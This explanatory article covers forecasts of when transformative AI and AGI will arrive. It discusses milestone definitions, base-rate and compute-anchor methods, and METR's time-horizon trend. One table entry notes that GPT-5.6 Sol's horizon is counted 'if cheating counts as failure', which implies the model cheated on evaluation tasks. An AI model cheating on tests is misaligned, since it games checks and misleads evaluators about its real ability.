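# Forecasting when transformative AI will arrive and who will control it

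## What is being forecast

AI forecasting is the attempt to predict when artificial intelligence will reach particular levels of ability and what will follow. The most ambitious forecasts concern transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Researchers extrapolate trends, build mathematical models, survey their colleagues and run forecasting panels. In late 2026, forecast dates ranged from 2027 to the early twenty-second century, partly because forecasters disagree about the technology and partly because they attach different meanings to the same words or quote different statistics from similar forecasts. Forecasters also ask which company, government or small group of people will control such a system.

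### How developers build a modern model

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how a program turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The developer starts with random weights and uses computers to adjust them step by step, first so the model predicts the next word in a vast body of text, then so it scores well on tasks such as fixing a program or solving a math problem. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough computers can run the model.

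AI progress depends on data, better algorithms and training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Compute is the easiest of the three to count. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress, puts OpenAI's GPT-3 at about 3 × 10²³ operations and GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, about 67 times as many. Because algorithms improve too, forecasters often use effective compute, which adjusts compute for those improvements. If a new method reaches the same ability with half the operations, effective compute doubles even if the hardware stays the same.

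Researchers measure the result with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that models score near the maximum and the test no longer shows which model is better. Developers also run models as agents, which work in a loop, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, until they finish a task or stop without finishing it.

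The leading developers have stronger models than the ones they sell. Anthropic, for example, began using its Mythos Preview model internally on February 24, 2026. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, gives the model's public date as April 7, six weeks later.

### The milestones

The table below lists milestones that forecasters have named, from the narrowest range of work to the widest. AC, SAR and TED-AI come from the AI Futures Project. HLMI and FAOL come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers.

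| Milestone | Test | Includes physical work? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | No |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI | No |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI can do most or all cognitive work about as well as skilled people | Depends on the forecaster |
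| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI matches or beats top human experts at almost every cognitive task | No |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | No |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes |
| Full automation of labor (FAOL) | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes |

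The AC test, explained in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), compares two losses, so a company can pass it without dismissing anyone. SAR also requires what the group calls research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. Superintelligence must be "much better" than the best humans, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines as a lead twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional. In the sequence AC, SAR, TED-AI and superintelligence, each milestone includes the work of the one before it, so a consistent forecaster has to date them in that order. The gaps between them may be weeks or decades.

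AGI is the loosest of these terms. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, Shane Legg coined it in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that a writer named Gubrud had got there first. Its tests have multiplied since:

- Sarma and colleagues ask for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level.
- *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured across ten domains taken from human intelligence testing. On that scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.
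- Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has a four-part test that includes robotics. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, faults it in both directions. An AI that could do remote jobs might fail for lack of robotic skill, while an AI that passed might be unable to carry out a long project or have a new scientific idea.
- The AI Futures Project uses AGI to mean TED-AI, which is a much higher bar than a well-educated adult.

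Under the looser tests, AGI is less demanding than TED-AI and could come before or after SAR, which requires brilliance in one field rather than breadth. The Levels of AGI framework, from Google DeepMind researchers, grades performance as emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso or superhuman, and grades generality separately, rather than setting a single threshold. This is a sensible way to describe a system, but a forecaster needs one event to put a date on. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, also finds that the framework ties its levels to human percentiles without fully specifying how.

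HLMI and FAOL are more demanding than TED-AI because they also cover manual work and take price into account. An electrician's job, for example, includes manual work, and a machine that did it well at ten times the wage would not count. Either milestone could come before or after superintelligence, depending on how fast robots improve. HLMI has also been defined differently. In the 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), it stood for "human-level machine intelligence" and meant machines that could collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

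Transformative AI has no row in the table because it is defined by its effects. A SAR might bring it about by speeding up research, while FAOL might be technically possible for years before society changed much.

### The official meaning of "Super Intelligence"

In US government documents, "superintelligence" no longer refers to a level of ability. On September 29, 2026, President Trump issued an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their correspondence, websites and reports. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explained that the new term covers exactly what US law already calls artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system, such as a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations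 or decisions toward objectives that people set.

The order leaves existing legal definitions alone for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*), but Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Giella found both terms on State Department and Energy Department pages, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". In the industry, "superintelligence" is usually written as one word and still means AI that exceeds human ability. A federal Super Intelligence Task Force is therefore not evidence that officials think such AI has arrived.

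### Possible, built and in use

Two people can expect the same future for AI and still give different dates for AGI because they define it differently. Suppose Ines and Tom both expect AI to outperform experts at desk work in 2031, robots to match tradespeople on skill and price in 2045, and most employers to take until 2065 to reorganize around the machines. When a reporter asks when AGI will arrive, Ines says 2031 because she has TED-AI in mind. Tom says 2065 because he is thinking of an economy that runs without human labor. The reporter mistakes their different definitions for a 34-year disagreement between experts.

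Sarma and colleagues separate three targets that forecasters tend to run together: technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society. Technical capability can mean either what AI already does or what a lab could get it to do. Grace and colleagues used the second meaning when they asked about specific tasks. They told respondents to call a task feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not any lab would choose to.

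Even careful readers confuse feasibility with adoption. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption" for both HLMI and FAOL, yet Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as a milestone that requires economic deployment. Grace and colleagues suspect that some of their respondents made the same mistake, which could be one reason why the survey's 50% date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, even though their definitions look nearly identical.

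Clearer definitions would not remove all disagreement about timing. Sarma and colleagues found that coworkers with much the same training and evidence often disagree widely even when they use the same definition.

### Dates as probabilities

A serious forecast divides 100% probability among all possible dates and "never". Here is an invented forecast for some milestone, made at the end of 2026.

| Period | Chance of arrival in that period | Running total |
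|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031 | 8% | 63% |
| 2032 | 7% | 70% |
| 2033–2040 | 15% | 85% |
| 2041–2060 | 8% | 93% |
| After 2060, or never | 7% | 100% |

The mode, or single most likely year, is 2028, with only a one-in-five chance. The median, the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival, falls in the middle of 2030. The median is later because the distribution has a long right tail, meaning the milestone cannot arrive much sooner than 2028 but can arrive much later. An average date would be useless because the forecast includes the possibility that the milestone never arrives, which has no date to average.

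A long tail also makes forecasts drift later. If the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2028, the forecaster crosses out the first two rows and rescales the remaining 70% to 100%. The median moves almost two years later, to the spring of 2032, although the forecaster has learned only that the early dates were wrong.

Real forecasts have this shape. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. Lifland has since replaced those numbers, but they show the asymmetry, with five years between the first two dates and more than fifty between the last two.

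*AI 2027* is the best-known case of readers confusing the mode with the median. The scenario, published in April 2025, depicts AI taking over AI research during 2027. Lifland, one of its authors, said in a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as the modal year or close to it. Their medians were later. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his from 2027 to 2028 before publication, and Lifland's median for AGI was 2031. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggested treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that progress would be slower in about four in five possible futures.

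Writing the scenario one period at a time also introduced a bias. A writer who chooses the most likely next event at each step leaves out unlikely delays, but over many steps some of them will probably happen.

When the group published a new model in December 2025, several news outlets reported that it had pushed back its forecasts. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said Kokotajlo was rolling back "his timeline for AI doom", and TechCentral.ie wrote that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027". The group replied in January 2026 with AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which objected that several articles had compared the old mode with a different kind of figure, the date the new model produces when every input takes its median value.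 Some articles had also presented the result as Kokotajlo's view, although the inputs were Lifland's.

On a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. The press was therefore right that the forecasts had moved later, but wrong to imply that the authors had ever been confident of 2027. The mistake was easy to make because the scenario had that year in its title, and the group conceded that it had not displayed its old medians prominently.

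### Forecasts with conditions attached

Many forecasts are conditional. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to date HLMI on the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", but attached no such condition to FAOL. The AI Futures Project admitted in August 2026 that it had never been clear about what its forecasts assumed. Its supplementary material implied that its dates allowed for government action to slow AI down, but some of its forecasters assumed no such action. Since then its dates have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

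The condition attached to a forecast can change its probability considerably. For example, a forecaster might give a milestone a 60% chance by the end of 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development and a 10% chance if somebody does, and think a slowdown is 30% likely. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. A headline could quote either 60% or 45% and accurately reflect the forecaster's beliefs.

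*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., November 2026) forecast that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and also called for such a slowdown. If the industry followed that advice and no SAR arrived in 2027, the forecast would not be wrong, because its condition would not have been met.

### Why control is harder to forecast than timing

Much of the evidence about timing is public, because outsiders can run benchmarks on released models, estimate training compute and read surveys. Control depends on which models a company runs internally, who may use them and for what, who could copy the weights, and what the company has agreed with its government. Developers keep most of this private to protect their business and security, and governments classify much of what they hold. Sarma and colleagues, who worked without classified assessments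 or proprietary information from the labs, warn that companies may hesitate to share even their measures of how far AI has automated their research, for fear of competitors, regulators and bad publicity.

Private facts now affect forecasts of timing too. Lifland and colleagues said their biggest reason for moving their dates forward was an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, of how fast research was going inside Anthropic.

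## Estimates from base rates and computing power

In 2020, forecasters had no good way to measure how close AI was to human ability. Benchmarks tested narrow skills, and better scores at labeling photographs did little to help predict when a machine might run a laboratory. Forecasters therefore based their estimates on how many years researchers had already spent trying to match human ability, or on how much arithmetic their computers could do. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI risk, published the best-known report using each method. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, later averaged five model-based forecasts, it gave those two reports 78% of the weight. Forecasters have since replaced both methods with better measurements of ability.

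### Laplace's rule of succession

A base-rate forecast estimates a technology's chance of success from how often similar attempts have succeeded, without considering how the technology works. This is difficult for AGI because nobody has succeeded yet. Dividing zero successes by 70 years of trying gives an annual chance of zero, which cannot be right, since many technologies arrived after long runs of failure. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace solved the opposite problem of how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen every day so far.

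Laplace's method treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p. Before seeing any evidence, the forecaster treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Failures then count against the high values. If p were 50%, ten failures in a row would be a one-in-a-thousand fluke, but if p were 1% they would be unremarkable. In general, n failures in a row have probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the forecaster weights each value of p by that amount and takes the average:

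chance of success in the next trial = ∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The first equals 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) and the second equals 1/(n + 1), so the answer is 1/(n + 2). A forecaster can get the same result by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then calculating the fraction of successes.

Researchers usually date their field from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, which makes 2026 the 70th year without AGI. The rule therefore gives a chance of 1/72, or 1.4%, for 2027. The chance of ten more years without AGI is the product of the yearly chances of failure, 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81, which cancels to 71/81. That leaves a 10/81 chance, about 12%, of AGI by the end of 2036. In general, after n failures, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1).

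The arithmetic is simple, but the forecaster has to decide what counts as a trial and when the trials began. The last two rows of the table below use invented figures.

| Start date and unit of trial | Failures so far | Trials in the next ten years | Chance of AGI in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, years | 70 | 10 | 12% |
| 2000, years | 26 | 10 | 27% |
| 1800, years | 226 | 10 | 4% |
| 1956, months | 840 | 120 | 12% |
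| 1956, researcher-years, if the total so far doubles | 1 million | 1 million | 50% |
| 1956, doublings of training compute | 60 | 20 | 25% |

Counting trials from 2000 is defensible if earlier computers were too weak to give anyone a serious chance of success. Measuring trials in months instead of years barely changes the estimate, because it multiplies past and future trials by the same factor. The estimate changes a lot if trials are measured in researchers or compute, because both have grown so fast that the next decade could contain a large share of all trials up to that point.

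### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Laplace's rule would have given absurd forecasts in 1956, although its numbers for the 2030s look reasonable. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) points out that the rule implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. With months as the unit, the ten-year figure rises to 99%. Anyone familiar with ambitious research projects would have known these probabilities were too high, and a forecaster who starts out far too optimistic will still be too optimistic after decades of failure.

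Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He generalized Laplace's rule by letting the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first trial. In the simplest version, if that chance is 1/N, the chance of success in the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n). Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson preferred a first-year chance between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure.

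To choose that range, he compared AGI with other ambitious projects. For example, he listed 11 major goals that scientific and technical fields had reached, which took a median of 75 years. He also considered how often new technologies transform work and society. He called all these arguments "fairly weak", because the comparisons were loose or the data were poor.

Davidson started the count in 1956 with a 1/300 chance of AGI in the first year, which gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. At the end of 2026, the same inputs give 1/370 for the next year and 2.6% for the next ten, about a fifth of Laplace's answer. Davidson's central estimate for 2036 rose to 8% when he counted researcher-years instead of calendar years, and to 15% when he used compute. He then averaged several versions, including a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs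 he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036.

His conclusion that decades of failure are only weak evidence that AGI is far off holds up well, though people often treat them as strong evidence. In his framework, seventy years of failure lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/370. An estimate below about 5% for AGI by 2036 must therefore come mostly from an initial belief that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

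The method's main weakness is that it deliberately ignores how capable AI has become. Davidson asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and then received only yearly figures on research effort and the news that AGI had not arrived. That person would make the same forecast for 2027 whether the best AI of 2026 could barely hold a conversation or could do a programmer's work for a day. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made his near-term probabilities of AGI too high, because AI was plainly well short of AGI, but by 2026 it probably made them too low.

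The framework also spreads probability fairly evenly over the trials, so it cannot represent a belief that AGI will probably arrive between, say, 2050 and 2070. Davidson sometimes adjusted his inputs when the resulting probability seemed unreasonable, so the framework is not an independent check on intuition.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when a project could afford enough computing power to train a "transformative model", a single AI model whose copies would together amount to transformative AI. The human brain was the only known example of general intelligence, so she used it to estimate how much computation such a model would need.

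Cotra first estimated the brain's speed. A separate report from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, estimated that 10¹⁵ operations per second were more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. It put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ below 10%. Cotra took 10¹⁵ as her central estimate and multiplied it by ten because human designs might be less efficient than evolution's. Her transformative model would therefore perform 10¹⁶ operations per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, such as three or four written words.

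Next, she estimated the model's size from existing networks, at about one weight for every 30 of those operations, or 3 × 10¹⁴ weights. That is slightly fewer than the number of connections between brain cells, and more than a thousand times as many weights as GPT-3 had.

She then estimated the computation needed to train it:

training compute = operations per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

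The estimate of roughly 20 trillion data points for a model this large came from scaling laws. These formulas relate a model's size, data and performance, and are fitted to earlier training runs.

Cotra was most uncertain about the length of a data point, which she called the effective horizon. This is how much experience a model needs before its developers can tell whether a change to its weights made it better or worse. A next-word prediction can be checked at once, but when a model is learning to run a company, the results of its decisions might take years to appear. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, so she split the range into short, medium and long horizons. A short horizon of 32 seconds gives 10¹⁶ × 32 × (2 × 10¹³), or about 6 × 10³⁰, close to her median of 10³¹.

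Two of Cotra's other estimates did not use the scaling laws. For the first, she calculated that a brain performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would perform 10²⁴ in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. She multiplied this by 1,000, partly because AI models already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. For the second, which was based on evolution, she assumed that 10²¹ animals were alive at any given moment in the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons. If each had a brain like that of a nematode, a tiny worm, performing 10⁴ operations per second, the total was 10⁴¹ operations.

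The table shows the medians from Cotra's own report, with the probabilities she assigned to each anchor taken from a summary by Epoch AI.

| Anchor | Assumption | Median training compute | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about 1,000 times what one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network needs 1 second to 17 minutes per data point | 10³¹ | 15% |
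| Genome | The model runs at brain speed but has only as many weights as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, and needs years per data point | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network needs 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network needs 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10³⁸ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much as all animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
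| None of these | Training takes more than any anchor predicts | No estimate | 10% |

Each median comes from a wide distribution. Cotra ruled out values below 10²³ operations, the amount used to train AlphaStar, a program that played the video game StarCraft, and partly discounted values up to 10²⁷. She reasoned that companies would already have built a transformative model if so little computation were enough. This raised the lifetime median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸.

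### When the computing power would become affordable

The second half of the method projected three trends. Epoch AI gives Cotra's assumptions as follows:

- The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, until a dollar bought about a million times as much.
- Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.
- Spending on the largest training run would double every two years from 2025, until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She based this ceiling on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

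Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020. If the price halved twelve times by 2050, a dollar would buy about 4 × 10²⁰. A project spending $500 billion, roughly 1% of US GDP by then, could then buy about 2 × 10³² operations. If algorithms had also become 1,000 times as efficient since 2025, those operations would be equivalent to about 2 × 10³⁵ with 2020 methods.

That is far more than the short-horizon anchor requires, somewhat more than the medium-horizon median and far less than the evolution anchor requires. Her probability for 2050 was the share of her overall distribution that lay below the affordable amount. The full model gave 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid implying too much precision.

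These were strictly probabilities that someone could afford the computation. Cotra thought they overstated the chance of transformative AI in the next few years, because a lack of data, testing or regulatory approval might hold up a project that could afford the chips. She thought they understated the chance late in the century, because researchers might have found a completely different route by then.

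### Do the anchors tell us anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had long warned about the dangers of AI, argued that the anchors were useless for predicting when transformative AI would arrive. A brain and an AI system use computation in different ways, so the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. Similarly, an engineer in 1890 could not have used the energy a pigeon burns to predict when airplanes would fly.

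Yudkowsky also expected researchers to invent new methods before brute force worked, so he thought 2050 was too late an estimate. In Scott Alexander's 2022 paraphrase, these methods would reduce the computation AI needed by moving it from something like evolution, which represents blind chance, toward something like childhood, which represents an efficient learner.

One reply is that Cotra's date is a soft upper bound. Epoch AI's summary argues that training one giant model is an unusually brute-force way to build transformative AI, so a cleverer method would bring the date forward. This is a good defense of the calculation, but not of using the date as a median forecast, because it implies that transformative AI will probably arrive sooner.

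Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, revisited the dispute in 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors*. He found that AI had improved since 2020 mainly through scale, as Cotra expected, and that no new paradigm like the one Yudkowsky described had appeared. The closest thing was a jump around 2024, when developers began letting models do more computation while answering a question. But Yudkowsky had argued that AGI would arrive before 2050 if either deep learning succeeded quickly or someone found a replacement for it. Deep learning now looks likely to succeed quickly, so he was probably right that Cotra's date was too late.

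The retrospective also found that the strangest anchors had little effect on the forecast. The model gives almost the same date using only the human brain anchor and a horizon of hours to days, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Errors in the estimated compute requirement also matter less than their size suggests. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, a tenfold higher requirement delays the forecast date by less than two years.

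In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers had been training models that were too large for the amount of data they used. A smaller model trained on more text did better with the same compute. More efficient training should bring transformative AI closer, but the finding pushed it further away in Cotra's formula, which based the model's size on the brain and now required more data at that size. One critic in the discussion of Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* objected that the anchors should not outweigh the fact that scaling had become more efficient. I find this objection hard to answer if the brain is meant to be more than a loose starting point.

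### Cotra's 2022 revision

In the same update, published in August 2022, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to about 2040. She gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

Her most important reason was that she had lowered the bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could then help to automate everything else. This also made short horizons more plausible. She had expected that learning unfamiliar skills quickly would require long horizons, but a model that writes code close to what it saw in training may not need that ability.

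She also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had estimated. She acknowledged social pressure in both directions, because a large revision would make her earlier judgment look worse, but most of her friends already expected AI to arrive soon.

A commenter on the post raised what turned out to be an important question. They asked whether she still believed that algorithms doubled in efficiency only every 2.5 years, since newer data suggested they doubled every year.

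### The input that was wrong

In 2025 John Crox evaluated a 2023 model by Davidson, which extended Cotra's framework to include the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. He compared the growth rates in this family of models with Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, most of Crox's criticisms apply to Cotra's report too.

Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and hardware prices. They left out the growing length of training runs, so their estimate of raw compute was somewhat low. Their large error was in algorithmic progress. They expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, but the measured rate was 200%, a tripling. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold they had forecast.

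Cotra's figure came mainly from a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained image-recognition programs dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, a landmark program from 2012. The requirement fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers could not aim at that goal as directly as at a narrow benchmark. Later research found that the rate can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become easy, and researchers had already made most of the savings, while the most advanced models still had plenty of room to improve.

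Going from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ operations to the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ requires a 10¹¹-fold increase in effective compute. The number of years this takes is 11 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the annual growth factor. The table counts from mid-2020 and holds each growth rate constant.

| Inputs | Annual growth in effective compute | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast: compute 2.8×, algorithms 1.3× | 3.6× | 2040 |
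| Hernandez and Brown's rate without Cotra's adjustment: algorithms 1.7× | 4.8× | 2036 |
| Measured algorithmic progress: algorithms 3× | 8.4× | 2032 |
| All measured rates: compute 3.6×, algorithms 3× | 10.7× | 2031 |

Correcting algorithmic progress alone moves the date by eight years, and correcting everything else adds only one more. The first row is earlier than Cotra's actual median of 2052 because she assumed growth would slow and gave weight to much larger requirements.

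The full models give a similar result. Davidson moved the median from 2053 to 2043 by adding AI-assisted research, and Crox moved it to 2030 by correcting the growth rates. The corrections therefore account for 13 years of the 23-year shift. Alexander notes that 2030 matches current opinion, but this is weak confirmation because many forecasters rely on the same growth figures.

Cotra herself had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. The blogger Nostalgebraist quoted this when arguing that the whole model depended on hardware continuing to get cheaper. Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* assumed faster algorithmic progress and found 2025 to 2040 the most likely period. Hobbhahn also criticized Cotra for using single values for uncertain growth rates. If she had given those rates a range, as she did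 for the anchors, the model would have given 2030 a probability above 8%.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines* (Hadshar, 2023) reported that the median moved to about 2080 when researchers kept Cotra's anchors but used superforecasters' predictions for some of the other inputs. With different growth rates, much the same framework has produced forecasts of 2030, 2052 and 2080.

### From the brain to scaling laws

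In 2023 Epoch AI published a successor called the direct approach, which kept the projections of affordable compute but used scaling laws instead of comparisons to the brain. These laws relate a model's training compute to how accurately it predicts human text. No model can predict it perfectly, because people are not fully predictable, but the gap between a model's error and the lowest possible error shrinks as compute grows.

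That gap also determines how easily a judge can tell the model's writing from a person's. Suppose each word of a human text adds an average of 0.01 to the natural logarithm of the odds that a person wrote it. An ideal judge who starts at even odds will reach odds of e⁵, or about 150 to 1, after 500 words. If more training halves the gap, the judge needs 1,000 words to become equally sure. The forecaster picks a length at which the model must pass for human, such as the length of a scientific paper. After allowing for real judges being less perceptive than ideal ones, the forecaster calculates how much training compute the model would need.

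The reasoning is that if experts cannot tell a model's papers from a scientist's, the model can probably do much of a scientist's work. Like Cotra's date, the result is best read as a soft upper bound, because a model could do valuable research without passing for human. The choice of length is a judgment call, like Cotra's choice of horizon. The scaling laws describe models trained to predict text, but developers now also train models by rewarding them for completing tasks.

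Once AI agents could do real work, researchers could test their abilities directly. METR began measuring the length of the software tasks that AI models could complete, and forecasters extrapolated the growth in task length instead of guessing how much computation a mind requires. Newer forecasting models of how AI might speed up its own development still use effective compute as an input.

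## Extrapolating measured capabilities

A time horizon measures an AI's ability by how long tasks take humans. A model with a two-hour horizon has about a 50% chance of finishing a software task that takes a human expert two hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long it can work unattended. An AI agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than the person. METR publishes the best-known series of these measurements, and many forecasts of AGI extend its trend line.

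### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program could score. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files was a shell script, took a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation took nine minutes, and speeding up a program for testing stock trades by a factor of 30 took eight hours.

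METR then timed skilled professionals as they attempted most of the tasks. It took the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts as each task's length, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. Each AI attempted each task about eight times.

The next step fits a curve to each AI's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

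Here t is the task's length, h is the AI's 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. A computer finds the values of h and β that best match the results.

The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon is h × e^(−1.39/β). If β is 0.86, the 80% horizon is a fifth of h, so a model with a two-hour 50% horizon succeeds 80% of the time on 24-minute tasks and 20% of the time on ten-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

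Finally, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against the release date for frontier models, meaning those that were the most capable when released, and fits a straight line. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line means exponential growth. Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, doubling about every seven months.

### The newest measurements

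In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The old suite had given a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, so part of the apparent speed-up came from changing the tasks and re-estimating the models.

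The table shows some of METR's estimates. The first four rows date from January 2026, before METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that March.

| Model | Public date | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
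| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | Too long for the suite to measure reliably |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours, if cheating counts as failure | 5 to 40 hours |

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time was about 110 days.

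### From two working days to a working year

Suppose the horizon was 16 hours on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A working month is about 167 hours, so a one-month horizon is log₂(167 ÷ 16), or about 3.4, doublings away. Multiplying by the doubling time gives 443 days at the rate since 2023 and 663 days at the rate since 2019.

| Doubling time | Working week (40 hours) | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
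|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days, the rate since 2024 | August 2026 | February 2027 | December 2027 |
| 131 days, the rate since 2023 | September 2026 | June 2027 | October 2028 |
| 196 days, the rate since 2019 | December 2026 | January 2028 | End of 2029 |

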